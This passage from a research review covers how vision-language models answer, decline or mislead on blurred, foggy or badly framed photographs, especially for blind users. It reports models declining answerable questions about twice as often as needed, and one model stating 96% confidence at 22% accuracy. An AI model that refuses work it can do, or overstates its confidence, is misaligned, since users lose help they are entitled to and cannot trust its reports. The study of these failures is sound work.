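| Decline only when the answer would be wrong | 84.1% | 100% | 0 | 295 |

The third rule is a perfect quality filter. It raises accuracy to 98.5%, but discards three right answers for every wrong one it prevents. The last rule, a perfect predictor of errors, would answer more than twice as many questions as the quality filter and make no mistakes. No real system could match either rule, but the last one shows that a filter should aim to predict errors.

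A quality filter also rejects the same photographs whichever model is used. Molmo captioned only 408 of the poor photographs correctly, so the filter would remove 408 right answers and prevent 722 wrong ones, a much better trade-off.

Whether to answer depends on the stakes too. If declining has no cost or benefit, and a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, a system should answer only when

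probability of being right > c ÷ (1 + c)

If a mistake is three times as bad as a right answer is good, the accuracy threshold for answering is 75%, almost exactly GPT-4.1's accuracy on poor photographs. A mistake about a medicine label might be 20 times as bad, which raises the threshold to 95%. Declining every poor photograph would then be better than answering them all, but a filter that predicted errors, rather than just detecting poor image quality, would be better than either.

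### Whether models decline at the right time

The usual way to predict errors is selective prediction, in which a system answers only when the model's confidence is above a threshold. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tests this on questions about videos. The method worked on ordinary material, but the model's confidence fell too little when the visual evidence got worse.

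Fauzan and Surya's results for small models in simulated fog and murky water show that a confidence threshold can fail badly. When visibility was 15.6 metres or less, three models were right on only 45% to 50% of the answers to which they had assigned a probability of at least 90%. An instruction to give a low number if the image was unclear didn't help. Qwen3-VL-2B still stated an average confidence of 96% in the thickest fog, where its accuracy was 22%.

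Offering the models an extra option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", worked better. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, which had to name an object from four choices.

| Visibility in fog | Wrong when it had to answer | Declined when it could |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 1% | 3% |
| 62.5 m | 3% | 12% |
| 31.3 m | 7% | 26% |
| 15.6 m | 26% | 64% |
| 7.8 m | 59% | 95% |

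The model declined more questions as its errors increased, but it declined too soon. At 15.6 metres, at least 38% of all the questions were ones it declined but could answer correctly when it had to. Some of those correct answers would have been lucky guesses, but if the model guessed only when it couldn't see the object, its 26% error rate means it guessed on about 35% of the questions. It therefore still declined nearly twice as often as it needed to.

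The wording of the option to decline also mattered. At 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B declined 85% of the questions with the original wording but only 53% when the option was "I don't know". SmolVLM2 chose the original wording for 96% of clean images, so that choice is useless as a warning from that model. When asked whether the box contained a particular object, the other four models declined at most 10% of the time at 7.8 metres, although their accuracy was close to chance. In the thickest fog they nearly always answered "No", apparently treating an object they couldn't see as absent.

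Running each question with and without the option to decline lets researchers measure what is lost when a model abstains. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) does this for medical images, with noise and blur that increase in steps until the picture is black. It notes that removing the option also changes the prompt and the available answers, so the comparison can't isolate why a model declines.

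Checking whether an answer stays the same when the image is blurred further seems to be a weak alternative. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the strongest blur lowered accuracy on RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects, from 92.7% to 56.8%. The answers that never changed were correct 93.3% of the time, barely above the 92.7% average for sharp images.

Models are also poor at predicting how much accuracy they will lose on damaged images. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested this by showing each model three sample questions at a given level of damage and asking how many of 100 such questions it would get right. Nearly all the models predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, but they got the size of the drop wrong. In every condition, the average drop of the other models predicted nearly every model's drop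 better than its own forecast did.

Unreliable confidence is a serious objection to abstention, but does not rule it out. A developer can start from measured error rates for each kind of fault and task, rather than from the model's stated confidence. Internal probability is still useful when damage is moderate. It failed in severe darkness in Ferdous's tests, but a simple check of the pixels could detect that condition. Ferdous recommends checking the image before it reaches the model, as do Fauzan and Surya, though neither study tested such a check combined with internal probability.

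### Delay, cost and the burden of another photograph

Checking and repairing an image takes time. In DocIntent, a question that needs one successful repair requires three VLM calls instead of one, plus the repair itself. The delay mainly affects difficult images, because the system answers immediately when it judges the original good enough.

Predicting whether a repair will work can save more time. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Restore*, trained a system to predict how each repair tool would change an image before running the tool. It made 42.5% fewer tool calls than a system that tried tools and checked the results, and its repaired images were slightly closer to the originals. But the researchers told the system which faults each image had, and they measured image fidelity rather than the accuracy of a VLM's answers.

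Asking for another photograph shifts the work to the user, which is hardest on people who can't see what went wrong. Of the 47 survey respondents who commented on the Be My AI app's feedback on photographs, 21 had mixed or negative experiences. One objected that calling a photograph bad isn't enough, because "you have to tell someone how to fix it". Even good advice won't help users who can't hold a phone steady.

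Garg and colleagues therefore argue that developers should first improve the models rather than put the work on users. They suggest using image generation to produce several versions of a badly framed photograph with the missing parts filled in. Any brand name added this way would be a guess, but disagreement between the versions could be a useful warning.

They also propose partial abstention, in which a system leaves out only the details it is unsure of. For the soup can, it could reply that this is Campbell's soup but that the variety is unreadable. The user then has a partial answer and can decide whether the missing detail is worth another attempt. For that attempt, specific advice such as "move the phone left, the label is cut off" would be more helpful than a general warning about quality. Respondents wanted this kind of guidance while taking the photograph, not afterwards.

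Researchers have begun to test whether models can advise users on how to take a better picture. *ProactiveBench* (2026) starts with an uninformative view, such as a hidden object or a damaged image, and lets the model request a change of angle or a better picture. A model may still recognise the object from the first view, so not making a request isn't always a failure. *ShutterMuse* (2026) tests whether a model can advise a photographer to keep, adjust or reject the current framing. It tests only composition, however, and a well-composed picture of a soup can may still show the wrong side of the label.

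Neither benchmark measures how long a blind user takes to get a right answer or how many photographs that requires, which are the things that matter most to the user. A trial could compare immediate answers, automatic image repair and guided retakes on those measures, and count the wrong answers that users accepted. It should also let people choose when to involve a sighted helper, because automatically sending a stranger a photograph of a pregnancy test or a personal letter could be worse than giving no answer.
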